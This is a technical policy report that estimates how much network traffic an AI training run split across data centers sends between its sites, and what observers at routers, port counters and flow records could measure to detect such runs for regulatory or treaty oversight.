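# Detecting AI training runs split across data centers from the network traffic between them

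## Why AI training is split across sites, and why overseers want to detect it

Traffic analysis has been proposed as a way to find out whether several data centers are jointly training one AI model. The chips in a training run constantly exchange data. When a developer spreads the chips across more than one site, some of this data travels between the sites over fiber, and an outsider might be able to observe how much data moves, when, in which direction and between which endpoints. Traffic analysis means drawing conclusions from these facts, called traffic metadata, without reading the content of the data. Regulators, parties to a treaty on AI, and intelligence agencies might use it.

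### What the chips exchange

A model like those behind today's chatbots consists of parameters, up to trillions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run sets those numbers in steps. In each step, the chips run a batch of data (mostly text) through the model, compare its predictions with the actual text, and calculate in which direction, and how strongly, changing each parameter would reduce the error. The result is the gradient, which has one number per parameter. The training program uses the gradient to adjust all the parameters slightly, then takes the next batch.

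A run's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations it uses, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, a feasibility study from a research group that tracks AI trends, implies about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, the largest run when the study came out in 2025. An H100, the NVIDIA chip that policy papers use as a standard unit, has a peak speed of roughly 10^15 operations per second, and Epoch AI assumes that training achieves 30 percent of a chip's peak. At that rate, one H100 would need about 50,000 years to train Grok 4.

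So developers divide the work over many thousands of chips. The simplest division is by data. Several copies of the model, called replicas, start out identical. Each gets its own share of the batch and computes a gradient from that share alone, and before any parameter changes, the replicas combine their gradients. With N replicas, equal shares, and g_i for the gradient that replica i has computed, the combined gradient is

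g = (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_N) / N

Every replica then makes the same update, θ ← θ − ηg, where θ is the parameters and η is a small step size. (Real training programs use more complex update rules, but they start from the same g.) An all-reduce is the operation that combines the numbers from all replicas and gives each one the result. This way of training is called data parallelism.

Suppose two replicas compute gradients of 0.4 and 0.2 for some parameter. The all-reduce averages these to 0.3, so both replicas make the same change and remain copies of one model. If they skip the exchange, they become two different models, each trained on half the data. Low-communication training aims to make the exchange rarer or smaller, but two sites must still exchange some data to train one model, and the case for detection depends on that traffic.

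Data parallelism is one of several ways to divide the work. Tensor parallelism splits single matrix multiplications over several chips. Pipeline parallelism gives successive layers of the model to different groups of chips, which pass intermediate results along. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden et al., 2026) describes how Meta arranges these in jobs that span several buildings. Tensor parallelism stays among chips that are close together, because it needs very fast links. Data parallelism uses the longest links, where delays slow training little because chips can send the gradient for one layer while still computing the gradients for others. In mixture-of-experts models, however, which hold many specialized sub-networks, the gradients grow with the number of experts, and Li and colleagues find that pipeline parallelism can then be the better choice between buildings. An observer who looks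 only for gradient exchanges could therefore miss such a run.

Epoch AI expects a large part of future compute to go to generating synthetic data and to the trial runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Both need much less coordination than pretraining, the long first phase of learning from text, so they are easier to spread across sites.

### Why developers split a run

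Developers split AI training across sites mainly because it is hard to find enough electricity in one place. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that the largest runs draw well over 100 megawatts, as much as about 80,000 households, and cites projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. In the United States, a request to connect a load of 200 megawatts or more to the grid takes over 55 months, Epoch AI reports, and utilities hesitate to build transmission lines for one very large customer that might go bankrupt.

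Smaller amounts of spare power are much more common. Epoch AI looked for gas plants in the eastern United States that stand idle most of the year. The best, in Maryland, had about 800 megawatts to spare, while 23 plants together had more than 10 gigawatts. Epoch AI modeled a hypothetical data center next to each plant, connected them with 4,800 kilometers of fiber, and concluded that a single training run could use them all. The network would add less than 1 percent to the cost of building the data centers. Li and colleagues at Meta also write that future models will need millions of chips and that power and grid limits compel the company to spread them over several regions.

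Chips also end up scattered because companies build where they can. Lagonsin (2026), in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*, reports on WhiteFiber, a cloud company that sells a way to link chips at separate sites into one cluster. It argues that city and telecom facilities with some spare power and fiber could join a shared cluster instead of operating alone.

Still, Epoch AI thinks most developers would rather not split a run. Each long link can fail, the engineering is harder, and every site needs its own permits. Staying on one campus also guards against the chance that a future training method will need more communication than long links can carry. Epoch AI expects companies to fill the largest campuses they can get and split runs only when they have no alternative, probably above 10 gigawatts. This forecast leaves out developers who want to hide a run, since they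 have a reason to split it at any size.

### How far apart the sites have been

Reports of "multi-data-center training" cover distances from a few hundred meters to a thousand kilometers, and the distance matters a lot for detection. In this report, a site is a data center or campus whose chips share a fast local network, and a wide-area link is a connection between sites, tens to thousands of kilometers long. Someone monitoring wide-area links will not see traffic that stays within a site.

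Meta's Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio, is one site in this sense. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes hundreds of thousands of GPUs (the chips that do the training) in several buildings, joined by miles of fiber and working as a single machine. Meta trained its Muse models on the first phase and plans to reach about a million GPUs.

The distances in Meta's earlier Llama 4 run are less clear. It used more than 100,000 GPUs in several data center buildings, and Li and colleagues report that Meta has run jobs of that size across buildings ever since. They do not say how far apart the buildings were, but they report that 99 percent of messages arrived within 40 microseconds inside a building and within 85 microseconds between buildings. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer of fiber, so the extra 45 microseconds allow for at most about nine kilometers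 of fiber, which would put the buildings in the same neighborhood, perhaps on one large campus.

Links of tens of kilometers are now a commercial product. WhiteFiber joined two data centers in Georgia, 83 kilometers apart, and offers them to customers as one cluster. Lagonsin reports that the link has a capacity of 136 terabits per second and a round-trip delay of 0.9 milliseconds, over 12 strands of dark fiber, which a customer leases without equipment and operates itself. *Scale-across AI*, a case study by the network supplier DriveNets, presents the link as the first commercial long-distance deployment of its kind. Both accounts rely on the companies' own claims about their product, and neither names a model trained on it, so they are good evidence that the link exists but weak evidence of how it is used.

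Google has the longest public record of training across data centers. The first Gemini report, *Gemini* (2023), describes combining large groups of Google's own TPU chips "in multiple datacenters" to train Gemini Ultra. Training used data parallelism between the groups and kept all replicas in step. A Google executive spoke at the time of "multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites", according to *multicluster training*, a set of reference notes on the subject. Google's report on a later generation, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), describes the same arrangement with several groups of 8,960 chips each, but does not give the distances between data centers. Epoch AI writes that the buildings were near each other. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, reported in 2024 that Google was upgrading the fiber at a cluster of sites in Iowa and Nebraska, three of them about 15 miles apart and a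 fourth some 50 miles away. None of these accounts links those sites to the Gemini runs. The hardware passage in Google's later *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* mentions only that training can run on multiple TPU devices, and does not say where they are.

OpenAI has confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5 on more than one cluster. Kryś and colleagues count it as a run split across data centers, but say the distances between the sites are not public.

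One company has demonstrated training across sites in different regions, and two others have announced the capability or are preparing for it. Microsoft announced in 2025 that its dedicated AI network, with a capacity of up to 400 terabits per second, allows training across several regions of its cloud. NVIDIA demonstrated such training at a modest scale with Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters. It first trained the model on 3,072 GPUs in one data center as a baseline, then across two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart to show that its software could handle the distance. At Meta, Li and colleagues are preparing for training across regions more than 200 kilometers apart, using a test network that includes spools of up to 500 kilometers of fiber.

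Synchronized frontier training in more than one building is therefore common. There is much less public evidence of frontier training over hundreds of kilometers, and an overseer who began watching wide-area links today might find few such runs.

### One developer or many participants

A single company is in charge of each run above. Kryś and colleagues call this distributed training and distinguish it from decentralized training, in which a community contributes the chips and no central entity coordinates the work. Policy writers often mix up the two, and inconsistent terms add to the confusion. Epoch AI, for example, uses "decentralized" in its title for a plan with one developer and 23 sites.

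Decentralized training exists, but only at a small scale. Startups such as Prime Intellect and Nous Research have trained models of around 10 billion parameters on GPUs on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. When Kryś and colleagues wrote, those models scored lower on benchmarks than others of their size, and no project had fully eliminated central coordination, though some aim to.

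The two arrangements would look different to someone watching a network. A company that splits a frontier run has a few very large sites joined by dedicated high-bandwidth links, and it has a legal department that a regulator can contact. A volunteer project has many small endpoints that come and go, and its traffic mixes with everyone else's. Most of what follows concerns single developers, because they have most of the compute. Kryś and colleagues expect the big cloud companies to stay ahead of volunteer projects, partly because the companies can adopt any useful method the volunteers invent.

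### The rules that a split run could escape

Several laws and proposals use training compute as a rough proxy for how capable, and so how dangerous, a model may be. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and it places extra duties on the developer of such a model. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI developers, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Both laws count all the compute that went into the model, wherever the chips were located, so splitting a run across sites does not exempt a developer, though it may help the developer avoid detection.

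Proposals for a treaty set much lower thresholds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban all training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10^22 FLOP upward. The ban would cover a run the size of DeepSeek-R1, which used roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP. To enforce it, governments would locate the world's AI chips and allow no group of chips larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities.

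Under such a size limit, one hidden group of 16 H100s is not much of a threat to the ban. At 30 percent of peak, the group performs about 5 × 10^15 operations per second, so it would reach 10^22 FLOP in 24 days but would need more than six years to reach 10^24. A hundred such groups would cross the 10^24 threshold in 24 days if they could train one model together without losing speed.

The same thing happens at the scale of existing laws. A cluster of 5,000 H100s running for 100 days performs about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, far below California's threshold, but eight such clusters training one model together would exceed it. An inspector who counted the chips at any one site would correctly conclude that it could not have done the run alone. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) use clusters of 5,000 chips as their example of what an inspection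 regime might wrongly leave out. They expect large runs to stay in a few big data centers while they are legal, and to spread across more sites once an agreement forbids them.

An overseer needs to know whether sites are being used together for a training run, and adding up their chips doesn't show this either. The total is only an upper limit on what the sites could do together, and for any large cloud company that limit will be far above every threshold because the company has so many chips serving customers.

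Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips rather than data centers, then having each facility account for its chip-hours until too few remain unexplained for a forbidden run. This would work without monitoring the network, but it requires either inspectors or secure hardware at every facility that matters, and most of that hardware does not exist yet. It also leaves open what to do about undeclared facilities.

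Kryś and colleagues discuss "compute structuring", in which a developer divides one training run into smaller parallel workloads at different cloud providers so that none looks large enough to report. They suggest that an overseer might detect this from how much data a group of chips sends and which internet addresses it communicates with, an idea they credit to earlier work by Egan and Heim. They are not very confident in this method. Providers would have to share information, since no single provider sees the whole pattern, and a developer who expects scrutiny could disguise the traffic.

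The proposal is to detect a split run from the traffic between its sites. An overseer would look for links that carry more data than the sites' other work would require, at times that match the expected pattern of synchronization, and would infer that the chips at both ends are working on the same model. To judge whether that model is over a threshold, the overseer would also need to know how many chips are at each end and how long they have been running.

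## How much traffic a synchronized training run sends between sites

How much data a split run sends over a wide-area link depends mainly on the model's size, the number of sites and the time between synchronizations. An outsider can guess these well enough to know roughly how much traffic to look for. The estimates below start from data parallelism with a full exchange of gradients at every step, as in the Gemini and Llama 4 runs. Low-communication training would send far less.

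### The volume of one exchange

If a model has P parameters and the training program uses b bytes for each number in the gradient, one full gradient takes up P × b bytes. A site with many replicas does not have to send every replica's gradient to the other sites. NVIDIA's training software adds up the gradients inside each data center, exchanges only the sums between data centers, and then distributes the result to the chips in each one. With this method, the traffic between sites does not depend on how many replicas each site holds.

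The usual method for the exchange is a ring all-reduce. Picture four sites in a ring, each of which cuts its gradient into four equal parts. In every round, each site sends one part to the next site, which adds its own numbers to it. After three rounds, each site holds the complete sum for one of the parts. Three more rounds pass the completed parts around the ring until every site has all of them. Each site has then sent six quarters of a gradient, or one and a half gradients. With S sites there are 2(S − 1) rounds, and each part is 1/S of the gradient, so

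data sent per site per step = 2 × (S − 1)/S × P × b

Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *The Life of a Token*, derive the same expression for a ring of single GPUs. They also consider a tree, in which partial sums travel up to a root and the result travels back down. A tree moves the same total amount of data as a ring, but participants near the root carry more of it.

With two sites, the formula reduces to P × b, so each site sends the equivalent of one full gradient and receives the same amount.

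In a hypothetical reference run, two sites train a model with 10^12 parameters, using 2 bytes per number and taking 20 seconds per step. Each site sends 2 terabytes (TB) per step, which averages 100 gigabytes per second, or about 800 gigabits per second (Gbps), in each direction. Epoch AI considers a run of 100 days in line with the training of Gemini Ultra, Llama 3 and Grok 3. Over 100 days, the reference run has 432,000 steps, and each site sends about 860,000 TB in total.

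Twenty seconds is a plausible step time for a run that existing laws would cover. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, the word fragment that language models process. The largest batch in DeepSeek-V3's training was 63 million tokens, according to Epoch AI. With a batch of that size, one step of the reference run takes about 3.8 × 10^20 operations. About 63,000 H100s running at 30 percent of their peak speed would finish it in 20 seconds. After 100 days, they would have performed 1.6 × 10^26 operations, somewhat above California's threshold.

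A rate of 800 Gbps is low for an AI network. On average, the reference run would use less than 1 percent of the 136 terabits per second (Tbps) that WhiteFiber's link in Georgia can carry.

### What raises or lowers the rate

The table shows what happens to the reference run when one of the assumptions changes.

| Change to the reference run | Data each site sends per step | Average rate out of each site |
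|---|---|---|
| None | 2 TB | 800 Gbps |
| Four sites instead of two | 3 TB | 1,200 Gbps |
| 5-second steps | 2 TB | 3,200 Gbps |
| 1 byte per number | 1 TB | 400 Gbps |
| 4 bytes per number | 4 TB | 1,600 Gbps |

The number of sites affects traffic the least. A site never sends more than two full gradients per step, however many sites there are. Adding sites can even reduce the traffic on a single link, because each site in a ring of three or more has two neighbors and can send half its data to each. With four sites, each link would then carry 600 Gbps each way, less than the one link between two sites carries.

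The step time matters more, and it depends on the chips and the batch. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, the size of the model actually drops out of the average rate. A model with twice as many parameters has a gradient twice as large, but each step also takes twice as long on the same chips. If F is the number of operations that all the chips together perform per second, and B is the number of tokens in a batch, a step takes 6 × P × B / F seconds, and the formula becomes

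average rate out of each site = 2 × (S − 1)/S × b × F / (6 × B)

So if a developer doubles the number of chips, the traffic doubles if the batch size stays the same, but doesn't change if the batch size doubles too. An observer who measured 800 Gbps would need a good guess at the batch size before concluding anything about how much computing power the run was using.

Training a mixture-of-experts model sends more data between sites than training a dense model with the same amount of computing. Each token passes through only a few of the experts, but the gradient covers all of them. In Epoch AI's example of a future run, the model has 18 times as many parameters as it uses for any one token, so the run would send 18 times as much gradient data per operation as one training a dense model with the same batch size.

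That example also lets us check the formula, because Epoch AI calculated the traffic itself. The model has 72 × 10^12 parameters, with 2 bytes per number, and trains at 23 sites in a ring. The formula gives 275 TB per site per step. Half of this, about 1.1 petabits (1.1 million gigabits), goes to each neighbor, which matches Epoch AI's figure. Each step takes about 5 seconds, so each link would carry an average of about 220 Tbps in each direction.

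Real traffic can exceed these figures. Packet headers add a little over 2 percent on the equipment in Juniper's test, described below. A developer may also skip summing gradients within each site before exchanging them between sites. If one flat ring ran through all the chips and crossed between the two sites once each way, the reference run would send about 4 TB in each direction per step instead of 2 TB. A developer with plenty of fiber has a reason to skip local summing, because it uses more memory, which can slow training. When Li and colleagues at Meta tried it with a 17-billion-parameter model, training was 6.8 percent faster where bandwidth between the clusters was very scarce, but slightly slower where it was not.

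Retransmitting lost packets adds more traffic. Scazzariello, Rotman and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering*, simulated two data centers with 32 GPUs each and a one-way delay of 5 milliseconds. When a 250-megabyte transfer from the remote site arrived during a burst of local traffic, the switch ran out of memory and dropped about 91 percent of the packets, and the sender had to retransmit most of the data. That figure shows how bad a collision can get and isn't a typical loss rate. An observer on the link would count every retransmitted packet, so the formula is better read as a minimum for a run that sends uncompressed gradients at every step.

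### Bursts, symmetry and duration

In each step of the simplest training program, the chips compute their gradients while the link is idle, then wait while the gradients cross it. On a link like WhiteFiber's, the reference run would need about 0.12 seconds to send its 2 TB at full speed, and the link would then be idle for 20 seconds. Epoch AI plans its network for this worst case. Its links would be busy for about 190 milliseconds in every 5 seconds, so they need a capacity of 6,000 Tbps to carry an average load of 220 Tbps.

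Researchers have measured this rhythm inside data centers. The 2025 study *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* recorded the traffic during one step of training a 145-billion-parameter model and found a regular on-off pattern that was predictable from the model's architecture and how the developer had divided the work. But most of that traffic comes from tensor and pipeline parallelism, and much of it would never reach a wide-area link. Li and colleagues report that only 11.3 percent of all traffic in Meta's cross-building jobs passes between buildings.

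Two sites send each other almost the same volume of traffic, even if one is much larger. Epoch AI's plan gives each site a share of the batch in proportion to its computing power, but the gradient is the same size no matter how many chips helped to compute it, so a 300-megawatt site would send as much as an 800-megawatt site. An observer therefore cannot learn from the traffic how the chips are divided between the two sites. With three or more sites, the symmetry is less reliable because a developer can run the ring in only one direction. Each link would then carry heavy traffic one way and little but acknowledgments the other.

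The traffic also has few endpoints. In a run split across two sites, each chip needs to exchange data with only those chips at the other site that hold the same slice of the gradient. *Handling inter-DC/Edge AI-related network traffic* (Fressancourt, Iannone and colleagues, 2025), a draft for the body that sets internet standards, describes a few large flows that start at the same time. A chatbot service, by contrast, sends traffic to many users.

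A large run sends this traffic for weeks or months, though not always at the same rate. Developers often start with small batches and enlarge them as training proceeds. Smaller batches shorten each step but don't shrink the gradient, so average traffic is highest early on and falls as the batches grow. In the reference run, an initial batch of half the final size would mean 10-second steps and average traffic of 1,600 Gbps.

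In synchronized training, every chip waits for the slowest one, so a fault at one site should slow the traffic in both directions at once, and a crash should stop it until the developer restarts the run from a saved copy. Such simultaneous pauses would be good evidence that two sites are working on the same job, but they are becoming rarer. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow et al., 2026) describes a network protocol that OpenAI and Microsoft use inside their largest clusters to keep runs going through most faults. When an optical part failed repeatedly for a minute during a run on 50,000 GPUs, throughput dropped by about 25 percent and then recovered without a restart. In the reference run, a drop of that size would lower the traffic from 800 to 600 Gbps for a minute. Some faults still end a run, such as a failure of the optical part in a GPU's own network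 card.

### How overlap flattens the bursts

Idle chips are expensive, so developers try to communicate and compute at the same time. The structure of a training step makes this fairly easy. The forward pass runs the batch through the model from the first layer to the last. The backward pass calculates the gradients in the opposite order, so the last layer's gradient is ready to send long before the first layer's. *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (2026) describes how a training step breaks down into hundreds of separate exchanges, with the number of exchanges roughly proportional to the number of layers.

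The backward pass takes about twice as long as the forward pass. If the reference run spreads its exchange evenly over the backward pass, it sends 2 TB in about 13 seconds, a rate of 1,200 Gbps. It then sends nothing for the 7 seconds of the next forward pass. The peak rate is only 1.5 times the average.

The developer can also fill the remaining gap. In the first half of a ring all-reduce, each site obtains the complete sum for its share of the gradient, which it can immediately use to update its share of the parameters. The sites then exchange updated parameters instead of completed gradients. The next forward pass needs the first layer's parameters at the start but the last layer's only at the end, so most of this exchange can take place during the forward pass. Meta does this in its cross-building jobs, according to Li and colleagues, and only the first layer's exchange holds up the computation.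 If the traffic were spread evenly over each pass, the reference run would send about 600 Gbps during the backward pass and 1,200 Gbps during the forward pass, and the link would almost never be quiet.

Some training programs concentrate their traffic in a shorter part of each step. If a site's share of the batch doesn't fit into the chips' memory, the chips process it in several micro-batches and add up the gradients. The total for a layer is complete only in the backward pass of the last micro-batch. With 16 micro-batches one after another, that pass lasts less than a second, and the reference run would need about 19 Tbps to send all its gradients in that time. A developer with a slower link would have to let the exchange continue into the next step's forward pass or let the chips wait for some of the data.

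Overlap works well even over long distances. NVIDIA's demonstration run between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, had a round-trip delay of 21 milliseconds, yet it reached over 96 percent of the throughput of the same training in one data center. NVIDIA's software cuts the exchanges into chunks and sends them during the computation. An overseer who searches for long silences and sharp peaks could therefore miss an efficient run. But overlap doesn't reduce the volume of traffic, and a steady, nearly symmetric 800 Gbps for 100 days is still unusual between two data centers.

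### Splitting the layers between sites

If a developer uses pipeline parallelism between two sites, what crosses the link is the activations, the intermediate results that one layer passes to the next. In the backward pass, the gradients of these activations return. Each token has one list of activations, whose length d is the width of the model, so

data sent each way per step = B × d × b

A dense model with 10^12 parameters might have a width of about 20,000. With the batch of 63 million tokens from above, the reference run would send 2.5 TB each way per step, or about 1,000 Gbps. This rate is close to the 800 Gbps for data parallelism, and the traffic is also symmetric.

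Fressancourt and colleagues write that pipeline parallelism exchanges less data than data parallelism, but this depends on the batch size. The activations sent in pipeline parallelism grow with the number of tokens in the batch, while the gradient sent in data parallelism stays the same size. For two sites, the volumes are equal when the batch size B equals P/d, the number of parameters divided by the model's width, which here is 50 million tokens. Tests by Li and colleagues are consistent with this. When bandwidth was scarcest, data parallelism was 28 percent faster for a dense model with a large batch, but pipeline parallelism overtook it as they made the batch smaller. Pipeline parallelism was 49 percent faster for a mixture-of-experts model with 128 experts. Such models are much narrower for their size, so their activations are smaller. At a width of 7,000, a model with 10^12 parameters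 would send only about 350 Gbps with the same batch and step time.

These figures assume that each token's activations cross the link once in the forward pass. Inside a building, Meta assigns layers one at a time to groups of chips in rotation, because this leaves fewer chips idle. If a developer did the same between two sites with a 100-layer model, the activations would cross after every layer and the traffic would be about 100 times as high, so nobody would choose this for a long link. Li and colleagues propose a schedule that needs fewer crossings, in which the data travels through the groups in order and then back again.

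The timing also differs because the sites send activations for one micro-batch after another, in many small transfers instead of one large exchange. *HyGra* (2026), which describes a network simulator, shows the bandwidth between machines settling at a steady level once the pipeline is full and falling to zero as the last micro-batches finish, which would leave a short gap in every step. *LLMPrism* (2025) reports that data-parallel and pipeline traffic are distinct enough to tell apart in flow data from a production training platform. That data came from switches inside the data center, where each flow has a source and destination address. An outsider on a wide-area link may have less information.

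*CrossPipe* (2025) argues that pipeline parallelism is the most feasible method between data centers, whereas Meta prefers data parallelism on the longest links. *GeoPipe* (2025) tested pipeline parallelism with 64 Huawei Ascend chips in three data centers, over links with a total bandwidth of 3.2 Tbps and a length of 120 kilometers.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning produces much less traffic. In the most natural split, one site trains the model, and other sites use copies of it to generate samples, which are the model's attempts at tasks. The training site must regularly send out its latest weights (the model's parameters) so that the samples come from a recent version. Traffic flows mostly out from the training site because the samples return as text, which is much smaller than the weights.

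By a rough calculation, the training site sends each generating site 2,500 times as much data as it gets back. Suppose the model again has 10^12 parameters at 2 bytes each, and the training site sends out a full copy every 10 minutes. Each update is then 2 TB, which averages 27 Gbps to each generating site, about a thirtieth of the reference run's traffic. If a site returns 10,000 samples of 10,000 tokens between updates, with 8 bytes per token for the token and its probability, it sends back 0.8 GB, or about 0.01 Gbps. The interval and the number of samples are guesses, but no reasonable choice would make the traffic equal in both directions.

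The outgoing traffic can shrink too. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that often more than 99 percent of the stored weights do not change between updates. If the training site sends only the changed weights, the generating sites can reconstruct the new model exactly, and the volume falls by a factor of about 100. The 27 Gbps would become 0.27 Gbps, which would be very hard to notice between two data centers.

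If several sites share the training as well as the sample generation, they also have to exchange gradients. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) treats this exchange as a separate channel between trainers, and without further savings its volume follows the same formula as before. But a developer has little reason to split the training across sites when most of the work is generating samples. Since Epoch AI expects a growing share of compute to go to generating samples, the heavy traffic of pretraining may come from a shrinking part of model development.

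### Measurements

The published measurements support the formula, but they come from small experiments or from inside data centers. In the master's thesis *Distributed AI fabrics* at the Politecnico di Torino, Camilli captured every packet while training DistilGPT2, which has about 82 million parameters. Two or four software containers on a single server stood in for the sites and synchronized through a ring all-reduce. The traffic volume was proportional to the number of bytes per gradient value, and the communication overhead grew linearly with the number of nodes, as the formula predicts for all nodes together. Because the containers shared one machine, the experiment can't show how distance affects the traffic.

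*Training over 50km 800GE Links with PTX Routers* (Shokarev, 2025) describes a test by Juniper, a maker of network equipment, that connected two NVIDIA machines through a 50-kilometer spool of fiber and used two GPUs in each. Each GPU had a 400 Gbps network card, so up to 800 Gbps could flow each way. The GPUs ran a standard benchmark that performs all-reduces on arrays of 4 to 16 gigabytes. Shokarev expected an average of about 200 Gbps, which matches an even split of the 800 Gbps over the four router interfaces that carried the traffic.

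The one-way delay was 245 microseconds, almost all of it from light traveling through the fiber. This initially slowed the exchange, because a network card can have only a limited number of packets under way before it must wait for acknowledgments. At this distance a single connection reached 32 Gbps, so filling a 400 Gbps card took at least 13 connections. The benchmark also needed much larger memory buffers than usual, and with these it came close to the practical maximum of about 390 Gbps per card. Li and colleagues saw similar effects on their own fiber spools, where large all-reduces needed manual tuning beyond 100 kilometers.

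Because of the limit on packets under way, a connection's maximum speed is inversely proportional to the distance. Over 1,000 kilometers, a connection with the same limit would carry less than 2 Gbps, and the reference run would need nearly 500 such connections. On a long link, a training run could therefore appear as several hundred medium-sized flows between the same two sites instead of a few large ones.

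Juniper's test shows that synchronized exchanges can fill a 50-kilometer link, but it is weak evidence of how a real run would look from outside. The GPUs performed one all-reduce after another instead of training a model, so the test had no training steps and no computation to overlap with the communication. Four GPUs also cannot reproduce the summing of gradients from thousands of chips, the collisions with local traffic that Scazzariello and colleagues simulated, or the faults of a run that lasts for months. The spool in the laboratory carried no other customers' data. NVIDIA's run between Chicago and Ashburn did train a real model over a long-distance connection, but NVIDIA published only the run's throughput, not the traffic on the link.

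## What can be measured at each point on a link

A gradient bound for another site passes from a chip's network card through the site's switches to a border router at the site's edge. An optical module turns the data into light, which travels over fiber to the far site, sometimes by way of a carrier or an exchange point, where separate networks hand traffic to each other. The reference run sends the same 2 TB past all these points every 20 seconds, but observers at different points learn very different things from it. The operator can time single messages, while someone with only a light meter on the fiber could not tell that the run had started.

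### The operator's own servers and switches

The operator can measure the most. *MegaScale* (2024) describes how ByteDance monitors training on more than 10,000 GPUs, with network measurements down to the millisecond. Every training step should produce similar traffic, so the system treats a sharp drop as a sign of a problem and starts recovery if the traffic stops.

*An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (2025) presents a newer tool that works at microsecond resolution. It records when each network card starts and finishes sending a message. Speeds calculated from single messages were too erratic, so the tool averages over a moving window, which is kept short because a long one would hide real changes.

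That window strongly affects how bursty traffic looks. In *On the Burstiness of Distributed Machine Learning Traffic*, Luangsomboon, Fazel and colleagues (2024) trained an image model with 25 million parameters on a small test network. Over intervals as long as 5 milliseconds, the peak rate was more than 60 times the average. The model was tiny by current standards and its traffic stayed within the lab, so the ratio is a poor guide to traffic between sites in a frontier run.

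The operator's job scheduler lists which chips are working on which job, so an overseer who could see its records would have little need for traffic analysis. But these records come from the party under scrutiny, and independent measurements inside a site are harder to get. The short connections within a rack are often copper. nacicankaya explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that copying traffic from copper takes active electronics that read and resend the signal, whereas a passive splitter can divert some of the light from a fiber.

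### Port counters

A border router counts the bytes that enter and leave through each of its ports. The count only goes up, so monitoring software reads it twice and works out the difference. In the form that Site24x7's *How are network interface metrics calculated using SNMP?* gives,

average rate = 8 × (second reading − first reading) / seconds between readings

where the 8 converts bytes to bits. In five minutes, the reference run goes through 15 steps and adds 30 TB to the count, which gives 800 Gbps.

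The counters are large enough for AI links. An older 32-bit counter restarts from zero after about 4.3 GB. Cisco says this takes 34 seconds on a 1 Gbps link, and at 800 Gbps it would take only 43 milliseconds. Fast ports therefore have 64-bit counters, which would take almost six years to restart at 800 Gbps.

A port counter records only the total amount of data, not who sent it. That total is what an observer wants when the link connects just two sites, but on a port that also serves customers, it mixes the run's traffic with everything else.

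One run can also use several ports. In Juniper's 50-kilometer test, Shokarev first had the router assign each connection to one of four interfaces. With few connections, some interfaces carried much more traffic than others, so an observer who measured one interface and multiplied by four would get the total badly wrong. Shokarev then had the router spread individual packets over all four interfaces, which made the loads equal, so the same calculation would work.

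### What five-minute averages do to bursts

Monitoring systems typically read the counters every five minutes, according to a post on the user forum of SolarWinds, which makes such systems. One forum post is weak evidence of general practice, but *Compact Data Structures for Network Telemetry* (2023) also says port statistics arrive on a timescale of minutes, and attributes this to the overhead of collecting and exporting the data.

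If the reference run uses the full speed of WhiteFiber's link, the 15 exchanges in a five-minute period take 1.8 seconds in total, and the link is idle for the rest of the time. The five-minute average is 800 Gbps, and it stays the same if the developer spreads the exchanges evenly over each step. An observer cannot work out the length of a training step from five-minute averages, because they show how much data crossed the link but not when it crossed within each period.

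Five-minute readings can even vary when the run hasn't changed. If a step took 22 seconds instead of 20, some five-minute periods would contain 13 bursts and others 14, so the readings would switch between about 690 and 750 Gbps.

*High-Speed Generation of Periodic Traffic Patterns on P4TG* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which bursts at 294 Gbps were so short that averaged measurements showed only 0.1 Gbps. A conventional monitor would have missed them, yet they cut other traffic on a shared 100 Gbps link to below 8 Gbps. Averaging can't hide a synchronized training run in the same way, because the run carries much more data in total than these bursts did.

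Short faults are easier to miss. If a failing part slows the reference run to 600 Gbps for one minute, the five-minute reading falls no lower than 760 Gbps, a 5 percent dip that could have many other causes. A crash that stops the run for ten minutes is easy to see, because at least one full reading period contains no training traffic. To see the 20-second cycle, an observer would have to read the counters at least every 10 seconds, and more often to learn its shape.

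### Flow records and packet sampling

An observer needs flow records to find out which machines are communicating. A flow is a series of packets with the same source and destination addresses, port numbers and protocol. Port numbers are labels in the packet header that identify a service or connection, not physical ports on a router. According to *Revealing Utilization at Internet Interconnection Points* (2016), the router records each flow's byte and packet counts, start and end times, and interface. The record does not include the packets' contents.

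Early routers processed every packet for these records. *SENSOR* (2025) explains that links then outgrew the routers' processing power, so manufacturers turned to sampling, in which the router examines one packet in every n and the analyst multiplies the result by n. *XNET* (Papastergiou, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) reports that large networks often sample 1 packet in 1,000 or fewer. *Reserved* (2020) used data from a large European exchange point that sampled 1 in 10,000. *Watching the IPv6 Takeoff from an IXP's Viewpoint* (2014) used data from another exchange point, which sampled 1 in 16,000 and kept the first 128 bytes of each sampled packet, enough for the addresses and port numbers.

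Such rates sound too sparse to be useful, but a training run sends an enormous number of packets. In Juniper's test, each packet carried 4,096 bytes of data. At that size,

2 TB / 4,096 bytes ≈ 490 million packets per step

and a router that samples 1 in 10,000 still picks about 49,000 of them. With random sampling, the typical error of a count is about its square root, here 220 packets or 0.5 percent. An observer could therefore estimate the volume of a single exchange to within about 1 percent. Smaller packets would only add to the number of samples.

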